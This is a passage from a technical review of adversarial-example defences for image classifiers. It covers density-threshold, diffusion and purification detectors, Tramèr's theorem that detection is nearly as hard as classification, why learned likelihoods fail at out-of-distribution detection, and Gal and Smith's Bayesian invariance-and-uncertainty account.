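There was hardly any such trade-off on the airplanes and frogs. For one version of the model, an informed attack with a change of 0.1 caused errors on 71% of images, and the logit test caught 2% of them. Li and colleagues conjecture that the attack had found a "hole" in the model, a place near its manifold where it wrongly assigns high density. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later included deep Bayes among thirteen published defences that failed against attacks tailored to them.

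Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran the clearest test of a density threshold in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They used a PixelCNN, the kind of density model behind PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 images and allowed attacks to change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Clean test images averaged 3.02 bits per value under the model, and they set the cut-off at 4.68 bits, which rejected 1% of clean images.

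| Attacker | Adversarial images caught | Likelihood compared with the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 99.7% | much lower |
| Aware of the detector | 0% | higher |

The gap of 1.66 bits per value adds up to about 5,100 bits for a whole image, so nearly all of the unaware attacker's images were less likely than an average photograph by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Yet other misclassified images within the same distance of the photographs had a higher likelihood under the model than the photographs themselves.

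Where adversarial examples lie therefore depends on what the attacker optimises. An attack optimised only to produce a wrong label tends to leave the data, because nearly every direction leads away from them. The 99.7% figure describes where such attacks end up, but it doesn't show where errors exist in general. The aware attacker's images don't establish the high-density view either, because an image can have a high likelihood under a PixelCNN without being typical of real photographs.

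### Detectors based on diffusion models

More recent detectors use diffusion models, which learn the gradient of the log-density, ∇ₓ log p(x), instead of the density itself. This gradient, called the *score*, points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length, the score norm, measures how steeply the log-density rises. The norm tends to be large in low-density regions and small near the data (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*).

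For a Gaussian, the score in direction i is −xᵢ/σᵢ². A point 0.1 from the centre in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a score of length 1,000 in that direction, while a point 1.1 from the centre in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 has a score of length 1.1. The score isn't necessarily a better detector than the density, though, because ordinary points are also off-centre in thousands of directions with small standard deviations. The score can also mislead because it is zero halfway between two equal clusters of data, even though the density there is low.

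Sun and colleagues found that the score norms of a batch of CIFAR-10 images rose steadily as the attack's limit increased from 0 to 8/255. This agrees with PixelDefend, which used a different type of model and found that ordinary attacks lower an image's density. However, detectors of this kind share the PixelCNN threshold's weakness to adaptive attacks. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion-based detector as vulnerable to attacks designed with diffusion models in mind.

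Zhou and colleagues return to the older approach of testing inputs in batches. They compare a batch of new inputs with a set of clean images, measuring how widely the classifier's internal features spread and how much those features change when noise is added. To set the cut-off, they pool the two groups, reshuffle them many times and record how large a difference arises by chance. This controls the rate of false alarms without a model of the density.

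Earlier tests of this kind worked less well on small batches. The usual statistic, which compares average features, detected attacks in 91% of batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. The new method detected essentially every batch of 10 with changes of up to 4/255, and Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack. However, it can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the data, such as a new camera, could cause a false alarm. Because it tests internal features, it doesn't directly show that the images themselves have low density.

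### Repairing inputs instead of rejecting them

Purification, the method behind PixelDefend, starts from the same assumption as a density threshold, but it raises the density of a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. Diffusion models usually do this in two stages. The first adds random noise ε to the image:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t increases. The noise drowns out the perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step, following the score towards higher density, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

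Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the picture's content. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a picture of a dog was still a dog after purification at a noise level of 60 but became a frog at 100. Their method uses the score norm to choose the noise level for each image, giving cleaner images less noise. They report that this improved accuracy on clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when the attack took the whole system into account.

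Purification is hard to evaluate because searching for errors through such a long process takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 against an attack that ignored the purification step, and about 10% against one that included it. They warn that attacks may still miss errors because of the computation required, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for purification than for an ordinary network.

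Purification is also limited when the attacker blurs, distorts or partly covers an image. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard purification kept an average accuracy of 43.2% on German traffic signs under such attacks, compared with 33.8% for adversarial training. Their own method reached 70.8%, but it has to know the type of change in advance. They suggest that standard purification does poorly because these changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, so plausible images of several classes may lie within the same distance of the attacked image. Moving the image to higher density can then produce a realistic image of the wrong class.

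### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting altered images has only a limited advantage over labelling them correctly. A classifier with a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr showed how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2 on at least as many images.

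If the detector accepts an input x̂, the new classifier uses the original system's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the new classifier looks for any accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and uses that input's label.

If x̂ is an altered version of x at most ε/2 away, the search always finds an input, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The input it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The original system correctly labels all accepted inputs within that distance, including this one.

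The two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, illustrate the factor of two. A detector that accepts only points exactly on one of the spheres can withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.3, the gap between them. A classifier that has to label every input can withstand perturbations only up to 0.15, half the gap.

This detector would be useless in practice, since it would reject a data point after the slightest rounding error. Tramèr's definition counts false alarms only on unaltered images, so these rejections don't count against the detector. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a measure in which the penalty for rejecting an input depends on the size of the perturbation.

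Tramèr's classifier is a kind of ideal purifier because it replaces a rejected input with a nearby acceptable one. Searching for that input is far too slow to be practical for a neural network, but it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. If a detector seems far more robust than the best classifiers are at half the distance, either it is a major unrecognized breakthrough or its designers tested it against weak attacks.

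Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known at the time. On CIFAR-10, the results for Deep Bayes implied at least 80% accuracy with rejection for changes of up to 26/255, while the best classifier had 44% accuracy at half that size. On MNIST, the results for the local intrinsic dimensionality detector of Ma and colleagues implied at least 99%, compared with 72% for the best classifier. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. Proven robustness results matched the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a detector had 37% guaranteed accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier had 39% at 4/255.

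The theorem shows that a density threshold that reliably stopped small perturbations would also solve much of the problem of robust classification, so a threshold is unlikely to be an easy way around that problem. It doesn't prove that thresholds must fail. It also doesn't apply to batch tests, which judge many inputs together, or to garbage images, which need not be near any correctly classified original. A threshold could still reject garbage images if the learned density is reliably low for them.

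## What a learned density measures, and what it cannot guarantee

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that learned densities are often high for images quite unlike the training data.

### House numbers more likely than photographs

Most of their experiments used Glow, a *flow model*. A flow model learns an invertible function f that turns images into points z with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image then follows exactly:

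log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x).

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The table gives average scores in bits per value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

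Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so house numbers were typically more likely than new photographs of the training classes by a factor of more than 10⁹⁹⁰. A threshold that rejects the least likely 5% of CIFAR-10 images would accept nearly all the house numbers. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, another common kind of density model, had the same problem. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Images of a single colour were the most likely, at 0.59 bits per value.

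Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the images vary. Suppose two collections have the same average image and the model's log-density curves downwards around it. The collection that stays closer to the average then gets the higher average log-density:

difference ≈ ½ Σ (curvature in direction i) × (difference in variance in direction i).

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the pixel variances of the house numbers add up to about 156, compared with 189 for CIFAR-10. In their words, the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that greying an image should raise the likelihood the model assigns to it, and it did.

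The difference in variance explains the direction of the gap but not its size. In a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, fitted to CIFAR-10, it would produce a gap of about 270 nats, while Glow's gap is about 2,300. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels. This may account for more of the gap, because a smooth patch is easy to predict from its neighbours whatever the picture shows.

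Whether a density model rejects a garbage image probably depends on the type of image. Density models easily reject static, but they might well accept the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues because these are often smooth and repetitive.

### The densest point is never sampled

Samples can be rare where density is high. In a Gaussian with 3,072 independent directions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, density peaks at the centre, where the log-density is about 1,500 nats higher than at a typical sample. But samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The probability that a sample falls within half the usual distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁰, because there is very little volume near the centre. If the centre is a plain grey image, it has the highest density of any image, but no sample will ever look like it.

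The *typical set* contains the points whose log-density is close to the average. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues suggest testing whether inputs belong to this set, so that unusually high density also counts as suspicious. For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images |

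and rejects the batch if the result exceeds a cut-off found by resampling held-out images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test caught 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. It failed in other cases, including a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. Images of letters had almost the same range of likelihoods as clothes under that model, and the test caught only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. The test also uses only the log-density, so an attacker who can raise or lower that number could presumably avoid detection by moving it close to the average.

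Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 75% of the time. In a long series of tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify excluding the all-heads sequence.

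They think the models are wrong about house numbers, which the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never generate. Such a mistake can have little effect on training. For example, there might be a million possible training images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the foreign images makes each of them slightly more likely than any real one, but the log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.01 nats.

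Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why the foreign images tend to be simple ones. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts all but a millionth of its probability in a flat, disc-like cluster, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁷ in the third. It puts the remaining millionth in a needle-like cluster, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁷ in the other two. The model's density is then ten times higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle. House numbers vary in fewer ways than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they could occupy such a needle-like region.

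Their remedy is to accept an input only if it has high density and the model's density has high local intrinsic dimension around it. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, treated high local dimension in a classifier's internal features as a sign of attack. The two measures differ, but a detector designed to catch simple out-of-distribution images may still be poor at finding adversarial ones.

### Density depends on the coordinates

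Better models would not remove every difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data are written in different coordinates. If z = f(x) for an invertible function f of one variable, then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The table describes the same two points in three coordinate systems.

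| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

In the first row, x = 0.1 looks like the outlier. In the second, the density is uniform and neither point stands out, so the typicality test can't separate them either. In the third, the ranking is reversed. No information has been lost, and the probability that x is below 0.2 is 4% in every row.

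Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether a point is an outlier should not depend on the coordinates used to record it. They prove that, for any density that is positive everywhere on a convex set, a change of coordinates can give every point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Learning a representation in which the data are Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which points are outliers.

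Zhang and colleagues object that a point outside the support of the data distribution stays outside it in any coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, so no point lies outside the support.

The argument about coordinates weakens comparisons between a house number and a photograph more than comparisons between a photograph and a slightly altered copy, because a smooth change of coordinates multiplies the density at nearby points by similar factors. For example, squaring every pixel value would shift the log-density difference between a mid-grey CIFAR-sized image and a copy 8 levels brighter by about 190 nats. The PixelCNN threshold of Uesato and colleagues caught only images that were at least 3,500 nats less likely than an average photograph. A strange enough change of coordinates could still remove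 that gap, but ordinary ways of encoding brightness would not.

Dividing p(x) by a second density that describes where outliers are expected gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. This requires an explicit assumption about the outliers, whereas a plain density threshold relies on an implicit one. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if outliers are spread uniformly. Adversarial examples are not spread uniformly, since an attacker chooses them.

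### A good model can still miss errors

A classifier that models p(x, y) might avoid some of these problems, because it only has to detect when an input doesn't fit its predicted class. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) examines whether such a model is guaranteed to detect these mismatches.

They first reply to the spheres argument. An attack that leaves the *true* density unchanged may still lower the model's density, depending on how the model is wrong at the point the attacker reaches. If the model assigns too little density to the right class there without assigning more to the other class, the total density is low and a threshold catches the attack.

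The spheres are also a special case because the classes never overlap. If a model q puts some inner-sphere density on the outer sphere, where the true density p of that class is zero, then KL(q‖p), the KL divergence averaged over samples from q, is infinite. Training by maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q) instead, which can stay small. Fetaya and colleagues therefore consider models that are close to the truth in both directions, and prove using balls and shells that even this does not guarantee safety.

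Take 100 dimensions and two equally common classes:

- Class 0 has 5% of its points in a ball of radius 1 and 95% in the thin shell around it, out to radius 1.1.
- Class 1 has 0.1% of its points in the same ball and the rest in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3.

The model is perfect for class 1. Its only simplification for class 0 is to spread the points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. The inner ball has only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007%, of the larger ball's volume, so the model assigns almost no class 0 probability there.

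| | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class 0 in the inner ball | 5% | 0.007% |
| Share of class 1 in the inner ball | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability of class 0 for a point in the inner ball | 98% | 7% |
| Probability of class 0 for a point in the thin shell | 100% | 100% |

The model classifies every point in the thin shell correctly, but each is within 0.1 of the inner ball. An attacker who moves such a point straight inwards makes the model predict class 1 with 93% confidence, although class 0 is still almost certainly right. Along the way, the true density rises about 740-fold and the model's density about 15-fold, so no low-density threshold will reject the result.

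The thin shell contains 95% of class 0, which is 47.5% of all inputs. (The formal statement guarantees only more than a third.) In this example, the model errs on 2.5% of unaltered inputs, and the two divergences are about 0.03 and 0.14 nats. In higher dimensions, the inner ball can hold a smaller share of class 0, which makes the error rate and both divergences arbitrarily small.

Their reply to the spheres argument doesn't help here because class 1 does occur in the inner ball. The model's density is exactly right for the wrong class but about 700 times too low for the right class. This also undercuts Li and colleagues' argument for deep Bayes, because a small divergence guarantees accurate densities only on average. The example shows that there can be no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Fetaya and colleagues wonder whether the model or the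 data is at fault.

### A few nats for the label, thousands for the image

Their experiments suggest that maximum likelihood training rewards correct classification only weakly. With ten classes, ignoring the label completely lowers a model's log-likelihood by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, while describing a CIFAR-10 image at 3.5 bits per value takes about 7,500 nats. A version of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class, trained by maximum likelihood, classified only 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83% but slightly lowered the likelihoods.

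The imbalance also weakens detection. A model can be 99.999% sure of a label when the right class's log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher than the others'. (Fetaya and colleagues give 6, which is the base-10 logarithm.) The log-likelihoods of ordinary images differ by far more than that, so an image paired with the wrong label doesn't stand out as an outlier.

They then attacked two versions of the model, one with the added loss and one that kept class information in a separate part of z. Besides the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used the *boundary attack*, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and also passed the density threshold, within a distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

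| Images | Attack | Unaware of the threshold | Aware of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold missed every image from the aware boundary attack, even though it rejected 21% of clean test images. On MNIST, the aware attack found no undetected errors, but it missed some that exist. The unaware version found undetected errors within the same distance for more than a third of the digits.

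Fetaya and colleagues investigated why by blending pairs of images from different classes, pixel by pixel. The aware boundary attack has to pass through similar images without being rejected. On MNIST, blends were much less likely than real digits, and only 0.5% of the paths between two digits stayed above the threshold for their entire length. On CIFAR-10, blends were on average slightly *more* likely than the real images, and all of them were above the threshold. The CIFAR-10 result fits Nalisnick and colleagues' finding about greying, since averaging two unrelated photographs also reduces contrast.

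A further experiment rules out the difficulty of classification as the cause. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 pictures. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again assigned blends as high a likelihood as real images. The result apparently depends on how much of the image is unrelated to its class.

### Attacking the likelihood itself

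An attacker can also target the density rather than the classifier. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, searched for small changes that make CIFAR-10 images as unlikely as possible under Glow. The table gives average bits per value. *Hybrid training* uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Largest change (levels out of 255) | Ordinary training | Hybrid training |
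|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

A model that considered every possible image equally likely would need 8 bits per value. After a change of only two levels, Glow gives a photograph a lower probability than that model would. This is partly because the changed photograph no longer resembles the data, but a drop this large is mostly due to the model. Someone could use such changes to make a system reject good photographs.

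The attack also works in the other direction. Changing one image of random noise by up to 8 levels lowered its score to 4.2 bits, close to the scores of real photographs. Noise can therefore pass a density threshold that would normally catch it.

Hybrid training makes the density much more stable and only slightly worsens results on clean images. This stability both helps and hurts detection, because a density that hardly reacts to small changes is also less able to reveal them.

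### What later density models improve

Some changes do help with foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection with flows by altering their layers, but this worsened the likelihoods on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN to give known outliers low density, and its likelihoods on ordinary images stayed high. That supports their view that the models are at fault, but the training requires examples of the outliers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, also give the usual foreign images lower density, but presents evidence that their densities there can be inaccurate.

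Diffusion models are not a general solution, even though they generate high-quality images. Kamkari and colleagues found that one trained on Fashion-MNIST still gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than Fashion-MNIST images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes diffusion models' exact likelihoods as having the same limitations as other likelihood-based methods. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, to test whether pixel space is the problem. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that this change of representation also changes what counts as low density.

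Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, followed up the experiments of Fetaya and colleagues with a diffusion-type model that computes a density for each class. It classified 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had better likelihoods than earlier generative classifiers, so high accuracy does not rule out good likelihoods. It also gave blends lower likelihoods than real images, which fixed the earlier problem. But when they attacked it with changes of up to 8 levels, it misclassified all 216 images they tried. They did not test whether a threshold on this better density would have rejected the attacked images.

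## Gal and Smith's reconciliation: invariance and uncertainty

Fetaya and colleagues' example shows that even a good density model can miss errors, yet Li's density threshold did catch attacks on MNIST. Gal and Smith think that this result and the errors on the spheres can both stand, because density was never the only condition. In their account, a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

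- It shares the invariances of the data, so its answer stays the same under every change that leaves the class alone, such as rotating a point around its sphere.
- It becomes uncertain quickly as inputs move away from the valid ones.

The first condition makes the model correct on valid inputs that were not in its training set, and the second keeps it from being confident about invalid ones.

### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

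Like Bekasov and Murray's model of the spheres, a Bayesian neural network averages over a distribution of weights ω instead of using a single set. All the likely settings fit the training data D, but they may disagree about other inputs. Gal and Smith measure this disagreement with the mutual information between the weights and the label y of an input x:

I(ω; y | x, D) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

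H is the entropy, which for two classes is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

Suppose two networks are equally likely. If both give a blurred digit a 50% chance of being a 7, the average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The digit is ambiguous, and learning its label wouldn't help us tell which network is right. If one network instead gives a 99% chance and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of nearby data.

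### The theorem

Gal and Smith consider two classes and a model whose output p, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. They choose a small ε, such as 0.1, and call a prediction confident if p is above 1 − ε or below ε. The proof has five steps:

1. Enlarge the training set with every version of a training point that a class-preserving transformation T can produce, meaning that p(y | T(x)) = p(y | x). This set may be infinite, but it exists only in the proof. The model trains on the original points and gets its invariances from its design.
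2. Call a network idealised if it outputs exactly 1 or 0, whichever is right, at every point of the enlarged set. An average of idealised networks has the same outputs at those points.
3. By continuity, every point x of the enlarged set has a ball around it, of some radius δₓ, in which the average stays confident of x's label. This is the lemma.
4. Call the average an idealised Bayesian network if its mutual information is above H(ε) everywhere outside these balls. For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is about 0.47 bits.
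5. Now take any input. Inside a ball, the model confidently gives the label of the ball's centre. Outside the balls, the entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so it is above H(ε). That is only possible if p lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the model is not confident. Adversarial examples require a confident prediction, so the input can't be one.

A model that memorised its training images and classified nothing else would also have no adversarial examples. Gal and Smith therefore care about coverage, the share of valid inputs that the model classifies confidently. Coverage is complete if every valid input is a class-preserving transformation of some training point.

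Bekasov and Murray found an extreme case of poor coverage on the spheres. Besides sampling, they tried the Laplace approximation, a low-compute method that fits a Gaussian to the distribution over weights. Its confidence in a wrong class never exceeded 49.9%, but its confidence in the right class on new points averaged only 50.1%.

### One training point per sphere

Unlike most datasets, the spheres have fully known invariances. Rotating one inner point in every possible way produces the whole inner sphere, so a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere. Its output depends only on an input's norm. For example, it might confidently classify inputs with norms between 0.98 and 1.02 as "inner" and those with norms between 1.28 and 1.32 as "outer", and be uncertain at every other norm.

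Gal and Smith reason through what idealised versions of several models would do on the spheres with a finite training set:

| Model | Errors on the spheres | Confident labels for garbage inputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Possible | Possible | High, but some labels may be wrong |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | Full |
| Bayesian network | None | None | Low |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | None | None | Full |
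| Nearest neighbours with a distance cut-off | None | None | Low |

Nearest neighbours would also reach full coverage if its distance measure ignored rotation. Gal and Smith argue that adding "don't know" as a third class would not fix the rotation-invariant network. The spheres have only two norms, so the network would need training examples of the third class at infinitely many others.

The third row describes real Bayesian models badly. Bekasov and Murray's sampled model had no rotation invariance, but it was still confident about most new points because it could only learn ellipsoids. A search could find inputs that made it lean towards the wrong class until they assumed that the weights were similar, which fits the fourth row.

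Gal and Smith derive from this a narrower version of the low-density view, in which a model's adversarial examples can lie only at low density if the model captures the invariances of the data. Networks that err on the spheres lack rotation invariance. On this account, Li's model probably had suitable invariances as well as a density. This is a conjecture, since Gal and Smith ran no experiments on Li's model. Attacks designed for deep Bayes later defeated Li's model.

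The narrower claim is also less informative than it sounds. With full coverage, the invariant model by assumption classifies every valid input correctly, so it can only misclassify invalid ones.

### Digits with a known density

To test these ideas on images, Gal and Smith built a dataset called Manifold MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit into a code of two numbers, kept the codes of the 0s, 1s and 4s, and placed a small Gaussian bump on each. The sum of the bumps is a known density over codes. They drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into training images. They could then estimate the density of any other image by averaging over the codes that might have produced it.

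When Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary network, the images' density fell on average as the images became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals. This agrees with PixelDefend's measurements. But random noise would also have moved the images off their two-dimensional surface, and Gal and Smith did not report how far such noise lowers the density.

For the Bayesian network, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that comes close to exact inference. The network's mutual information was high where the density was low. They compared mutual information and density on inputs decoded from a grid of codes, so they showed this correlation only along the learned surface, not away from it.

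They then tried to change the predicted labels with the momentum iterative method, which had won an attack competition in 2017. The table compares its success rate with that of random noise of the same size.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise | HMC network, attack | HMC network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 32% | 23% |

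At 0.2, the average entropy of the predictions on attacked images was 0.59 for the HMC network and 0.03 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network assigned nearly all the probability to a single class even when it was wrong.

The attack was barely more effective than noise against the HMC network, but noise was far more effective against that network than against the ordinary one. The attack may also have been too weak. It drew a new set of weights for each gradient calculation, so no single step targeted the averaged prediction that the network uses.

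HMC is too slow for large networks, so a common substitute is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and treats the varying predictions as samples from a Bayesian one. On MNIST, Gal and Smith found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty, meaning places far from the training data where the dropout network was confident but HMC was not. They used these holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attack queries the network on a grid of codes, picks the low-uncertainty codes farthest from the training data, and decodes them into images. In a test with only 15 images, 76% of the results were garbage images with over 90% confidence, compared with 60% for a gradient attack.

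Different dropout networks have different holes, so averaging several networks covers some of them. When Gal and Smith used mutual information to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs, the AUC rose from 0.63 with one dropout network to 0.77 with five. Even the ensemble therefore ranks a harmless image as more suspicious than an attacked one nearly a quarter of the time.

### What the definition already contains

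The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its definition of an idealised Bayesian network, which is confident only near correctly labelled points. Gal and Smith acknowledge that their theorem is not an existence proof, and say the interesting question is whether real networks come close to the definition.

The lemma also doesn't limit how small or large the balls can be. If a network's output changes steeply, δₓ could be a millionth, and the network would have to reject a valid image after almost any noise was added. If the output changes slowly, a ball could include inputs that look nothing like its centre, and the confident label would still count as correct in the proof.

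Gal and Smith also set no limit on how large a "small" change can be. In the spheres example, moving a point from norm 1.02 to norm 1.28 changes the model's answer from a confident "inner" to a confident "outer". Both answers are reasonable, but the definition would count the moved point as an adversarial example unless a step of 0.26 is too large to be "small".

The second condition is hard to meet even with perfect inference, according to D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible when the outputs are numbers rather than classes. A Gaussian process has a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related before training. If K is the matrix of kernel values between training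 points and σ² is the noise in the outputs, the variance of the predicted function at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where X stands for the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The second term is the uncertainty that the training data remove.

With the popular RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2l²), a Gaussian process's variance grows with distance from the training data, as Gal and Smith need. After one noiseless observation, the variance is 1 − exp(−distance²/l²), which is zero at the training point, 63% of its prior value at a distance of l and 98% at 2l.

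The kernel of a ReLU network depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. Uncertainty estimates fail most clearly for a ReLU network without biases, because its output grows in proportion to the input. All such networks that give the right output at x also give the same output at 100x. Exact inference therefore leaves no uncertainty anywhere along the ray from the origin through x, even far from the data.

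In experiments on data from two Gaussian clusters, D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of several common network designs gave uncertainty that did not reflect where the data lay. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly. Gal and Smith had already noted that the condition depends on the kernel, and that networks with sine activations approach an RBF kernel.

D'Angelo and Henning add that the two aims may conflict. Prior knowledge helps a model generalise because it determines predictions where there are no data, but it usually applies across the whole input space, so it can also remove uncertainty about invalid inputs. The conflict doesn't arise on the spheres, because rotation invariance doesn't determine predictions at other norms. Whether it arises for photographs depends on which invariances the designer builds in.

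### Which invariances?

For photographs, class-preserving transformations include every change after which a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody can specify all of these, and Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) note in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that it is unclear how to check the condition in practice.

Gal and Smith reply that test accuracy provides indirect evidence. A model with no errors on the data distribution must give the same answer before and after a class-preserving transformation, except on a set of probability zero. They treat accuracy above 99% on MNIST as a sign of high coverage. But this evidence is weak, because Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network made no test errors on the spheres even though most of its coefficients were wrong.

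A lemma by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, suggests how hard the first condition is to meet. If a distance measure always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no mistakes with just one labelled example per class. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. The same reasoning applies to invariances. If we knew all of them, one training point per class might be enough, as it is on the spheres, but most of the difficulty of recognising images would then lie in listing the invariances.

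Building in only some of the right invariances can make a network easier to fool. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied two images, one with a white dot and one with a black dot on a grey background. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the two images are 2 apart, so the best flat boundary is 1 away from each.

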